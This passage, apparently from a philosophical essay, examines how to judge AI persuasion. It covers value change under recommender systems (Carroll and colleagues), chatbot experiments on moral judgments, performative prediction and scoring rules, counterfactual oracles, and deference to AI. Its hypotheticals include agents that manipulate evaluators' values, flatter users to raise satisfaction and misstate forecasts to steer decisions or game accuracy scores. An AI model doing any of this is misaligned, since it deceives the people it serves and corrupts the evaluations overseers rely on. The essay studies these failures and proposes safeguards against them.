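A stronger objection to even-handedness is that it can misrepresent lopsided evidence. The debates about COVID-19 claims showed that a politically divisive question can still have a right answer. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.95 that a tax cut raised employment, and a reader starts at 0.8. An answer that gave both sides equal space and moved her to 0.5 would increase her squared distance from the informed credence from about 0.02 to 0.20. Stray's rule might favor such an answer if one side considered any plain statement of the evidence unfair.

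Measures of bias can have the same flaw. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two AI models as graders of paired answers to opposing political requests. When Claude was the grader, it marked a pair as uneven if one answer was notably more persuasive, for example because it had deeper arguments or better evidence. This standard makes sense when both sides have good evidence, but when they don't, a model could fail just by reporting the evidence honestly.

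Anthropic's constitution partly avoids the problem by requiring Claude to be factually accurate and to offer multiple perspectives only where there is no consensus. But Claude then has to judge whether a consensus exists, and under the constitution it should follow the evidence even where official scientific bodies disagree. If it misjudges, it could present a settled question as disputed or leave out a real disagreement.

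A model can reduce this risk by answering the factual and moral parts of a question separately. For the tax cut, it could first say that the evidence strongly suggests employment rose and explain the main reasons for doubt, then set out the arguments about whether the extra jobs were worth the lost revenue. The developer can score the first part for accuracy and ask people on both sides whether the second part represents their views fairly.

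## Persuasion that changes the evaluator's values

Scoring an agent on the facts and leaving the values to the evaluator works only while her values stay the same. Suppose a patch prevents 100 failed payments for every double charge it causes. The evaluator considers one double charge as bad as 200 failed payments, so she rejects it. She then works for months with an agent that always presents failed payments as the real harm, and comes to consider a double charge only as bad as 50 failed payments. When a similar patch arrives, she approves it, even though she had the facts right both times.

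The accuracy test cannot assess this change. A scoring rule compares a credence with a fact, and no fact makes either 200 or 50 the correct figure. The informed-judgment test uses the same reviewer with better information as its baseline, so the result depends on whether that reviewer has the old values or the new ones.

### Beliefs mixed with values

An apparent change in values is sometimes a change in beliefs. If the reviewer lowered her figure because the agent misled her about how quickly customers get refunds, the developer can correct that belief and see whether her figure goes back up.

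Usually, though, the developer sees only her verdicts, which depend on both. Carroll and colleagues point out that methods that use people's behavior to learn what they want also pick up their mistakes, moods and cravings. Such a method might infer that people want clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Trying to learn people's biases along with their goals does not solve this, because behavior alone cannot in general reveal both. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term *cognitive state* for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an AI's actions.

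### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their framework is called a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. At each step $t$, the AI takes an action $a_t$, which can change both the state of the world, $s_t$, and the person's cognitive state, $\theta_t$:

$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim T(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. Two versions of one person can therefore give the same event different scores.

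In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob score each step as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Original Bob never wants to see this content, even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants it. Over three steps, original Bob gives a total score of 30 to an AI that does nothing and −300 to one that always shows the content. Influenced Bob gives these AIs −300 and 300 respectively, and no policy is best for both versions of Bob.

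One could have Bob score each step by the values he holds at that step, which is roughly what happens when a developer trains a recommender system to maximize clicks over time. Showing the content then scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. Over two steps, the total is 0, less than the 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it is 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so an AI that plans three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because it favors clickbait, which attracts attention now but reduces trust later.

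Most people would side with original Bob, but the scores alone cannot justify that choice. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with energized Diana. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

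A score of −100 may be too small for something original Bob objects to so strongly. But if he can change the result by making his score −1,000, influenced Bob can make his own score more extreme too, and neither has a reason to stop. Anyone who sides with original Bob and energized Diana must be relying on something the scores don't include, such as how the change came about.

### Choosing which self judges

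Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for an AI that can change the person it serves. Five of them show the main options.

| Standard | Whose values judge the AI | What the AI does to Bob and Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Nothing |
| Final | The person at the end | Influences them |
| Natural | The person as they would have become without the AI | Nothing |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
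| Every self | All the versions the AI could bring about | Nothing |

The initial standard can lock people into the views they already hold, even though it looks safe. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the AI will keep him one, and if he loses interest, the AI will try to revive it.

Judging persuasion by what a person valued beforehand can also push them away from the values this test is meant to respect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy. With an AI's encouragement he becomes one, and he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because the test still relies on the values of his earlier, ambitious self.

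Under the final standard, an AI has an incentive to change people so that they rate it highly. Even over a single step, showing Bob the content earns 100 from influenced Bob, while doing nothing earns 10 from original Bob. Training a language model on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles this standard.

The natural standard is close to the counterfactual reward functions that Everitt and colleagues propose. It lets people's values develop, but only as they would have without the AI, so the AI gets no credit for helping someone improve beyond that. It also fails the poet, who would have stayed ambitious without the AI. A privileged standard works if the developer picks the right self. The obvious candidate is the person's fully informed self, but philosophers dispute its authority.

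The last standard, a milder alternative to banning influence, requires every self's approval. It protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer from nudging Diana. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that such caution would often favor inaction in practice, and that AI systems will shape people's preferences anyway. They propose letting an AI pursue a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. For example, the AI should not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should endorse the result on reflection.

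Kanwal and Tran measure that endorsement from the person's final state, so Bob would presumably give it after being influenced. Their proposal must therefore rely on its other limits, including one on manipulation, to protect him. The proposal is a sketch, so a developer would still have to decide how much change to allow.

### Approval before and after

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people's biggest decisions. As Friedman (2015) explains in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, substantially changes their core preferences, or does both. The first kind of change is *epistemically* transformative, and the second is *personally* transformative.

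In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. Your friends and family have all done it and say it is the best thing ever. But they are judging as vampires, so you can't tell from their enthusiasm whether the change is good by your present values.

Persuasion that changes people's values is a problem for Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's popular test of nudges, under which a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein's *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) concludes that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they choose.

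Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why asking people both before and after their values change doesn't solve the problem. He uses the example of two people whom a government might nudge to adopt a child. The numbers represent how much each person values life with the child and life without.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
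| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Neither person's values would change if they didn't adopt. The happy parent approves of the nudge afterward, but only because adopting changed their values. Requiring approval beforehand as well blocks that nudge. The unhappy parent, however, prefers parenthood both before and after, so the nudge passes, even though it replaces a life they would have valued at 120 with one they value at 12.

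Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and gives each self's values some weight. If the unhappy parent's present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, parenthood scores

$$0.75\times128+0.25\times12=99,$$

compared with 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails. A nudge has to pass this weighted comparison both beforehand and afterward.

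For the happy parent, though, the same weights give parenthood a score of 38 and the child-free life 12. Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge this person to adopt, although the example was first used to show that such a nudge seems wrong. The nudge would be impermissible only if the future self got less than about 3% of the weight.

The weights given to each self can make the test reject Bob's influence and accept Diana's. Suppose each self's three-step total measures how much that self values the outcome. If Bob gives his influenced self a quarter of the weight, the conspiracy theories score −150 and doing nothing scores 30, so the influence fails. If Diana gives her energized self more than 55% of the weight, the nudges pass. But an AI could defeat the test by making influenced Bob more enthusiastic. If he valued the outcome at more than 1,020 instead of 300, the conspiracy theories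 would pass with the same weights. Pettigrew lets people ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but that exception would not exclude a self who merely adores a product.

Many people have never decided how much weight their future selves should get. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would choose weights favoring the nudge. Otherwise it would be using its power to shape its citizens' aims. He suggests that this objection may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. That could include a company whose AI model advises millions of people.

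### How the change comes about

Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally work toward values they do not yet have, a process she calls *aspiration*. Someone who is bored by jazz but suspects it has value they are missing may listen carefully for weeks until they love it. They cannot fully justify the effort beforehand, because they do not yet appreciate that value, but their suspicion gives them a reason to start.

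Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* applies this idea to AI, arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement counts against locking people into their current values. Ammann compares the aspiring listener with someone whom a cult drugs and pressures into loving jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it. She provisionally judges legitimacy by how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender system keeps suggesting it is somewhere between these two cases.

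In John Christman's 1991 account of autonomy, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. The absence of resistance does not count if something impaired their ability to reflect, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. This is stricter than asking whether someone endorses their values now. Influenced Bob may be delighted with his new outlook, but if he would have objected on seeing how the AI chose his videos, the outlook fails Christman's test.

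### Schooling, addiction, conversion and easy satisfaction

These accounts give different results in familiar cases, such as a school teaching a reluctant child to love reading, an addiction, and the apostle Paul's sudden conversion on the road to Damascus, when he was persecuting Christians.

In the last case, from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves that better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied.

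| Case | Approves before? | Approves after? | Can stop it? | Accepts how it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant reader | No | Yes | No | Usually, in later life |
| Addiction | No | Often not | With difficulty | Rarely |
| Sudden conversion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alice | No | Yes | If she notices | Probably not |

Approval before and after the change does not distinguish the reader's case from Alice's. Ammann's criterion cannot justify compulsory schooling, since the child has little control over her schooling. The criterion also counts against a sudden conversion that the convert considers the best thing that ever happened to him. Christman's condition gives more plausible results, but it is hard to apply to young children, who cannot yet reflect much on how their desires develop. Perhaps schooling is justified because it makes the child better able to question what it taught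 her. The assistant did the opposite for Alice by quieting the worries that might have made her reconsider.

Addiction is the easiest case to judge when the person wants to quit. A contented addict is harder to judge, because their satisfaction gives no evidence against the process that made them addicted. A developer would have to ask whether the drug or product has impaired the person's ability to reconsider, which requires some standard of good reflection.

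There is some evidence that AI models can affect people as the assistant affected Alice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people, on flattering advice about personal conflicts. In one, people discussed a conflict of their own in a live conversation with a model. Compared with people who talked to a less flattering model, those who talked to a flattering one rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. These may be changes in belief about who was at fault, but they also make people easier to please, because a user who feels in the right has less use for unwelcome advice.

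Sycophancy does not always do harm. In the *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) experiment, the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's choices more alike and, on questions with a right answer, more accurate. According to the paper, the results may differ on subjects tied to people's identity.

### Experiments on moral advice

Several recent experiments suggest that chatbots can change people's moral judgments for weeks. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a duty not to harm, and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again.

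Each chatbot strengthened the kind of reasoning it used. Two weeks later, when people judged the dilemmas without help, those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot still leaned more toward rules than the other group. The gap was 0.53 standard deviations, down from 0.90. The corresponding gap in outcome-based reasoning fell from 0.98 to 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may just have remembered their earlier answers.

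A second study of 274 Americans tested whether the influence spread to other subjects. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not been built to argue about, such as compulsory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot made people lean more toward rules, and people who leaned that way were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect. The analysis estimates only the effect that works through people's moral leanings, which is weaker evidence than a direct drop in support. Still, a developer who checked only the topics a chatbot discussed could miss much of its influence.

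In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5.

| Direction of argument | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
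|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. Average ratings stayed steady after neutral chats, but high ratings could have fallen while low ones rose, leaving the average unchanged. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They also found that people rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, and infer that people did not notice its influence, though asking them directly would have been better evidence.

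In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a single counterargument from a language model led about a third of participants to reverse their judgment of a trolley problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' moral ratings also shift with the order of the cases, so some movement is unsurprising. More worryingly, the chatbot's instructions determined which way people moved. If a chatbot can make people stricter or more lenient on request, their agreement is poor evidence that it gave them better reasons.

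None of these experiments shows whether anyone's values changed legitimately. Researchers could find out more by telling participants afterward what instructions the chatbot had, giving them the best arguments on the other side, and asking them to judge again. A developer who trains a model on people's moral feedback could use the same check. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that such training should follow legitimate changes in people's preferences and may ignore other changes. A change that disappears once people learn how it came about is a good candidate to ignore.

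## Influence that makes a belief true

*Performative influence* changes a belief and, through it, the facts the belief is about. Suppose depositors follow an analyst's opinion of their bank. If an AI agent convinces the analyst that the bank will fail, the depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

The outcome of an ordinary prediction doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A forecast of rain doesn't bring rain. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect outcomes, covers those that make themselves true, like the one about the bank, and those that make themselves false. The second kind can be useful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness early enough to prevent it.

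### A bank that fails because an analyst expects it to

Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the analyst's credence in failure is below 0.3, and a 95% chance otherwise. Her credence starts at 0.25. The table shows her expected squared error at each credence, given the chance of failure that credence would produce.

| Credence in failure | Chance of failure | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
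| 0.25 (start) | 5% | 0.0875 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 |

An agent that persuades her to move to 0.95 passes the accuracy test because it makes her more accurate, even though it ruins the bank. Persuading her to move to 0.05 would have improved her accuracy by exactly as much and left the bank standing. The test can't rank the two beliefs because it measures only how well each matches the outcome. They also tie under the logarithmic score. If a panic made failure 99% likely, a credence of 0.99 would have a penalty of only 0.0099, and the belief that ruins the bank would score better.

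A developer who waits for the outcome can get an even more misleading result. If the analyst had kept her credence at 0.25, the bank would probably have survived. But once it has failed, that credence has a penalty of 0.56 and her new one almost none, so the agent seems to have corrected a serious mistake.

The result of the informed-judgment test depends on when the baseline evaluator, an informed outsider, assesses the bank. Before the message, the evaluator would put the chance of the bank failing at 0.05, so the message fails the test. After the panic starts, the evaluator would put it at 0.95, so the message passes.

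### Fixed points

Let $f(p)$ be the chance of an event when the evaluator's credence in it, or a published forecast of it, is $p$. A *fixed point* is a value of $p$ for which $f(p)=p$, so the credence or forecast matches the chance that results from adopting it. For the analyst's bank, the two fixed points are 0.05 and 0.95.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether a forecaster who wants the best expected score will report a fixed point. In their bank example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the squared penalty, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which is not a fixed point because the chance of a run is then 0.946. The expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

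Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. Suppose the chance of failure is $0.24+0.2p$, so that 0.3 is the only fixed point. The forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by forecasting about 0.23, which makes the actual chance about 0.29. Slightly understating the risk reduces accuracy very little, and it calms depositors, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the best-scoring report is not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate given its own influence. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best report is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can design a score that brings the best report as close to a fixed point as desired. But this score must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities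 than at others, and no proper score can achieve this closeness with three or more possible outcomes. When there are several fixed points, the special score also favors either the lowest or the highest, so the forecaster still has a reason to prefer calm or panic.

Another approach is to hold the chances fixed while the forecaster picks its report, then update them and repeat. If the first forecast for the analyst's bank is 0.25, the next is 0.05 and stays there, but if the first is 0.35, the next is 0.95. The forecaster no longer has a reason to steer the outcome, but the bank's survival depends on an arbitrary first forecast.

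### Fitting beliefs to the world

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves used cases like these to question whether rational belief is a matter of pursuing accuracy. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, respond to three of them:

- Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is a fixed point, but only 0 and 1 guarantee a perfect score.
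- Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. The only fixed point is 0.5.
- Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with a chance of $1-0.5x$, where $x$ is her credence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten is a coin toss and her total expected penalty is 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten are certain to come out, and her total penalty is only 1.

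Emily's case is the most worrying for the accuracy test, because an agent could pass by talking an evaluator out of something she can plainly see, as long as this made enough of her other beliefs come true.

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's cases mix up two evaluations. A belief is good insofar as it fits the world, whereas an act, including the act of adopting a belief, is good insofar as it changes the world for the better. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he picks up margarine, he has made a mistake in shopping. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record, and she should not fix it by swapping what is in his basket.

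By this standard, Emily is irrational if she denies that the child is there, because her own evidence shows that a different belief fits the world better. Bob may have any credence, and Alice should have 0.5. Sometimes no belief is acceptable. If Alice's boss were certain to promote her when her credence was below one half, and certain not to otherwise, any credence she adopted would be wrong. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and attribute it to the situation.

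Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, agrees that rational belief should "match the world, not … mold the world", but concludes that it therefore does not simply aim at accuracy. Suppose your chance of doing a handstand equals your confidence that you can, and you start at 0.5. A formula that holds the world fixed gives a credence of 1 an expected squared error of 0.5, even though anyone who adopted that credence would be exactly right. This happens because the formula scores the credence in situations where nobody has it.

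Konek and Levinstein think it does, as long as people gain the accuracy in the right way. They compare gaining it in the wrong way to giving your partner socks for her birthday along with a pill that makes her want socks.

On either view, the analyst's improved accuracy does not justify the agent's ruining the bank. Persuading her was an act, and Konek and Levinstein hold that judging an act by the accuracy it produces is a practical evaluation, like judging it by the money it makes. But their standard for beliefs does not show which of the analyst's two fixed points is better, since each matches the world that results from her holding it.

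### Holding the world fixed

A developer could score both of the analyst's credences against the chance of failure that applied before the message. Under this scoring, moving her credence from 0.25 to 0.95 raises her expected penalty from 0.0875 to 0.8575, so the message that ruins the bank clearly fails the test.

With this repair, the test favors messages that fit the situation the agent finds, even a bad one. Suppose a panic has already begun, and the analyst puts the probability of the bank failing at 0.4 when the actual chance is 95%. A message that calms her to 0.05 would save the bank, but because the test holds the chance of failure at 95%, her penalty rises from 0.35 to 0.86. That message fails the test, while one that moves her to 0.95 passes.

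### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer:

1. The oracle makes a forecast.
2. With a small probability, a mechanism hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
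3. Otherwise, people read the forecast and the oracle gets no reward.

The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It cannot gain by making a forecast come true, because it is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads, and those have no influence on what happens.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when they were public, because public forecasts raised profits. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate for that company.

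Such errors can be welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that will prove false because someone acted on them. In the bank example, though, the result again depends on where the analyst starts. If she starts at 0.25, the oracle says 5%, which is also true once she reads it. If she starts at 0.4, it says 95% and confirms her fears.

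The method also requires the developer to withhold some answers and still find out what happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is withheld.

### Making predictors compete

An agent can give a separate forecast for each possible response instead of a single forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast makes many infections look likely, and distancing always prevents them, no single forecast can be right. A conditional forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is right whatever policymakers do.

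But a forecaster can then steer the choice between responses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a decision maker who wants a project to succeed and has two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, she picks the first option, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic penalty is 0.69. If it falsely gives the first option a 20% chance, she picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56. She doesn't discover the lie because she never tries the first option.

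Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one for its score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision maker toward a predictable option, since that helps its rivals equally. If one forecaster lies in a way that would change the decision maker's choice, a rival can earn a higher reward by being accurate.

Hudson proves that she will then choose the option she most prefers, assuming that the forecasters know the true probabilities and play their best responses to one another, and that she judges each option by its most favorable forecast. In a toy experiment, training with this kind of competition could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned. But two copies of one model may not know the true probabilities, because they may share a false belief that neither would correct.

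In the bank example, competing forecasters could tell the analyst that the bank has a 5% chance of failing if she publishes a reassuring opinion and a 95% chance if she publishes a warning. She would then know that the outcome depends on what she publishes, which she could not have learned from either number alone.

### Judging the change by its value

Accuracy still does not determine which opinion the analyst should publish. The obvious reason to prefer the reassuring one is that depositors keep their savings. So the developer can require the analyst's belief to match the chance that results from it, and separately ask whether the agent changed that chance for the better.

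The first requirement keeps the agent from using the second to justify a convenient lie. If the bank would have a 30% chance of failing even when everyone was calm, the agent should not tell her the chance is 5%, even if the false figure might do a lot of good.

People can also disagree about what counts as better. If the bank is already insolvent, reassurance may only delay its failure while more people deposit money. Those who judge the result therefore need to look beyond the next few weeks. The agent should also be unable to influence their standards, since it could otherwise succeed by lowering them.

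### When approval makes a project succeed

The same problem arises when an evaluator controls the resources that a project needs. Suppose an agent proposes a new checkout system to the manager of the online shop. If her credence that it will succeed is at least 0.6, she gives it a full team, and it has an 80% chance of success. Otherwise, it gets only leftover staff time and has a 10% chance of success. Her credence starts at 0.3, which gives her an expected penalty of 0.13.

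If the agent persuades her to move to 0.8, her belief matches the new chance, but her penalty rises to 0.16 and the agent fails the accuracy test. If the agent talks her down to 0.1, her penalty falls to 0.09 and the agent passes. The test favors discouragement because a likely failure is easier to predict than a likely success.

If the chance is held at 10%, the encouraging message scores even worse, with a penalty of 0.58. A counterfactual oracle would also tell her 10%, since that is the chance of success if she hears nothing. Both repairs prevent the agent from helping a project succeed through encouragement, even when the project deserves to succeed.

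Competing forecasters would tell her both that the project has an 80% chance of success with a full team and that it has a 10% chance without one. She could then consider whether success is worth the cost. If a full team costs $500,000 and a working system would bring in $400,000, she should refuse, even though her approval would probably make the project succeed. If the system would bring in $1 million, the expected revenue with a full team is $800,000 and approval looks sensible, unless the team could do something more valuable.

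A project's success after the manager approves it is weak evidence that the agent gave good advice, because her support might have made almost any project succeed. For an oracle that recommends research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding its choice alongside a randomly picked project and rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. The manager could run two small pilots with equal staff and budgets, one chosen by the agent and one picked at random from the other proposals. If the agent's choices did no better than the random ones over many such trials, the successes would be due to her backing, not the agent's judgment.

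## Persuading an evaluator to defer to a reliable AI

If an agent's picks beat the random ones in trial after trial, the agent could urge the manager to stop examining its reasons and accept its choices. *Deference* means adopting another's judgment because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it. An agent that wins someone's deference influences all their later judgments, so it gains far more than it would from a single explanation.

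The argument for allowing this is short:

1. The AI is right more often than the evaluator.
2. An evaluator who adopts the judgments of a more reliable source will be right more often.
3. Influence that makes an evaluator more accurate is legitimate.
4. So persuading the evaluator to defer to the AI is legitimate.

The third premise is the accuracy test, which needs a limit on the methods of persuasion, as the invented study showed. An agent that faked its track record to win trust would fail a process test. But deference doesn't have to bypass a person's reasoning, because a reviewer who has studied a genuine track record has reasoned about whom to trust. The first two premises hold for some questions but not others.

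### What deferring requires

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a formal definition. Let $P$ be a person's probabilities and $P'$ an adviser's. The person treats the adviser as an *expert* on a subject if, for every claim $H$ about it,

$$P(H\mid \text{adviser has }P')=P'(H).$$

If the AI gives a patch a 90% chance of being sound, the reviewer does too. She defers to both the AI's information and its reasoning.

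She shouldn't do this if she knows something relevant that the AI doesn't. In Elga's example, a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that someone has secretly been seeding the clouds. The person who seeded them should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning about it. Elga calls this treating the adviser as a *guru*:

$$P(H\mid \text{adviser has }P')=P'(H\mid X),$$

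where $X$ is the person's extra information. With an AI this is often easy, since a reviewer who knows that the shop is about to change payment companies can tell the AI and ask again.

Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. Someone whose forecaster predicts a rain of eggplants should conclude that the forecaster has gone mad. People also shouldn't be certain that they can pick good advisers.

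There is a further problem if the adviser doubts itself. Suppose an AI is only 70% sure that its probabilities are the ones to follow. A reviewer who supposes that they are is certain of something the AI doubts, so she cannot match all its probabilities. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, therefore propose a different standard, under which people defer to an expert if they would rather have the expert's probabilities guide any decision than use their own. They prove that this is equivalent to *total trust*:

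$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X\mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t]\ge t.$$

Here $\pi$ is the person's probabilities, $X$ is any quantity and $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is the expert's estimate of it. If the person learns that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, the person's own estimate should be at least $t$. If they learn that it is at most $t$, their own should be at most $t$.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that someone totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when they expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable proper measure. Expecting greater accuracy on just one such measure isn't enough. In a case adapted from theirs, a reviewer gives every patch a 40% chance of being sound. The AI gives half of them a 90% chance, and 80% of those are sound. It gives the rest a 40% chance, and none of those are sound. Adopting the AI's estimates would cut her average squared error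 from 0.24 to 0.165. But suppose she approves only patches that are at least 85% likely to be sound. If she followed the AI, she would approve the half it rates at 90%, when she should approve none, because those patches are only 80% likely to be sound.

Total trust can be limited to one subject, and it doesn't require adopting the expert's exact probabilities. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is sometimes overconfident. When she puts the chance of rain at 75%, the listener's best estimate is 70%. The listener would rather bet with Alice's probabilities than with their own initial ones, but would do better still by correcting hers for overconfidence.

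### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's view should *replace* a person's own reasons on the question. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski 2017), a reply to critics, explains that the replaced reasons don't disappear and still support beliefs outside the authority's scope. If a reviewer accepts an AI's verdict on a patch, her memory of a month spent on refunds no longer affects her view of whether the patch is sound, but it can still affect how many people she thinks the help desk needs.

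The main argument for replacement comes from Joseph Raz. Suppose the reviewer is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions. If she overrules the AI in a random quarter of those cases, she will be right 88.75% of the time, compared with 95% if she always accepts its answer.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that always following an authority doesn't require replacing one's reasons, since a person could consider all their reasons and still give the authority's view enough weight that it always wins. Always following the authority also isn't the best policy, because someone who follows it except when they *know* it is wrong will do better. If the reviewer could prove the AI wrong in two of every five cases where it errs, she would be right 97% of the time.

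Lackey also asks how an authority's claim could seem absurd to people who have set aside everything else they know about the subject. Zagzebski answers with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. The patient trusts the belief that nobody should take that many pills more than the belief that the doctor is an authority, so the patient stops treating the doctor as one. Lackey thinks this comparison sounds just like weighing.

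Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence. Jurors, for example, hear experts for both sides and make up their own minds. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises another objection to letting an expert's judgment replace one's own, which is that experts may exploit the trust placed in them. Hexsel defends a narrower version of replacement, in which people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases, and argues that it doesn't leave them vulnerable to such experts.

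Weighing her own opinion alongside the AI's answer helps the reviewer in practice, even when it never changes the verdict. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI's answer is 98% likely to be right when she agrees with it and 89% likely when she doesn't. If she had replaced her own reasons with the AI's answer, she would treat both cases as 95%. And 70% of the AI's mistakes fall among the 32% of questions where the two disagree, so she can check those questions first. This advantage shrinks if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

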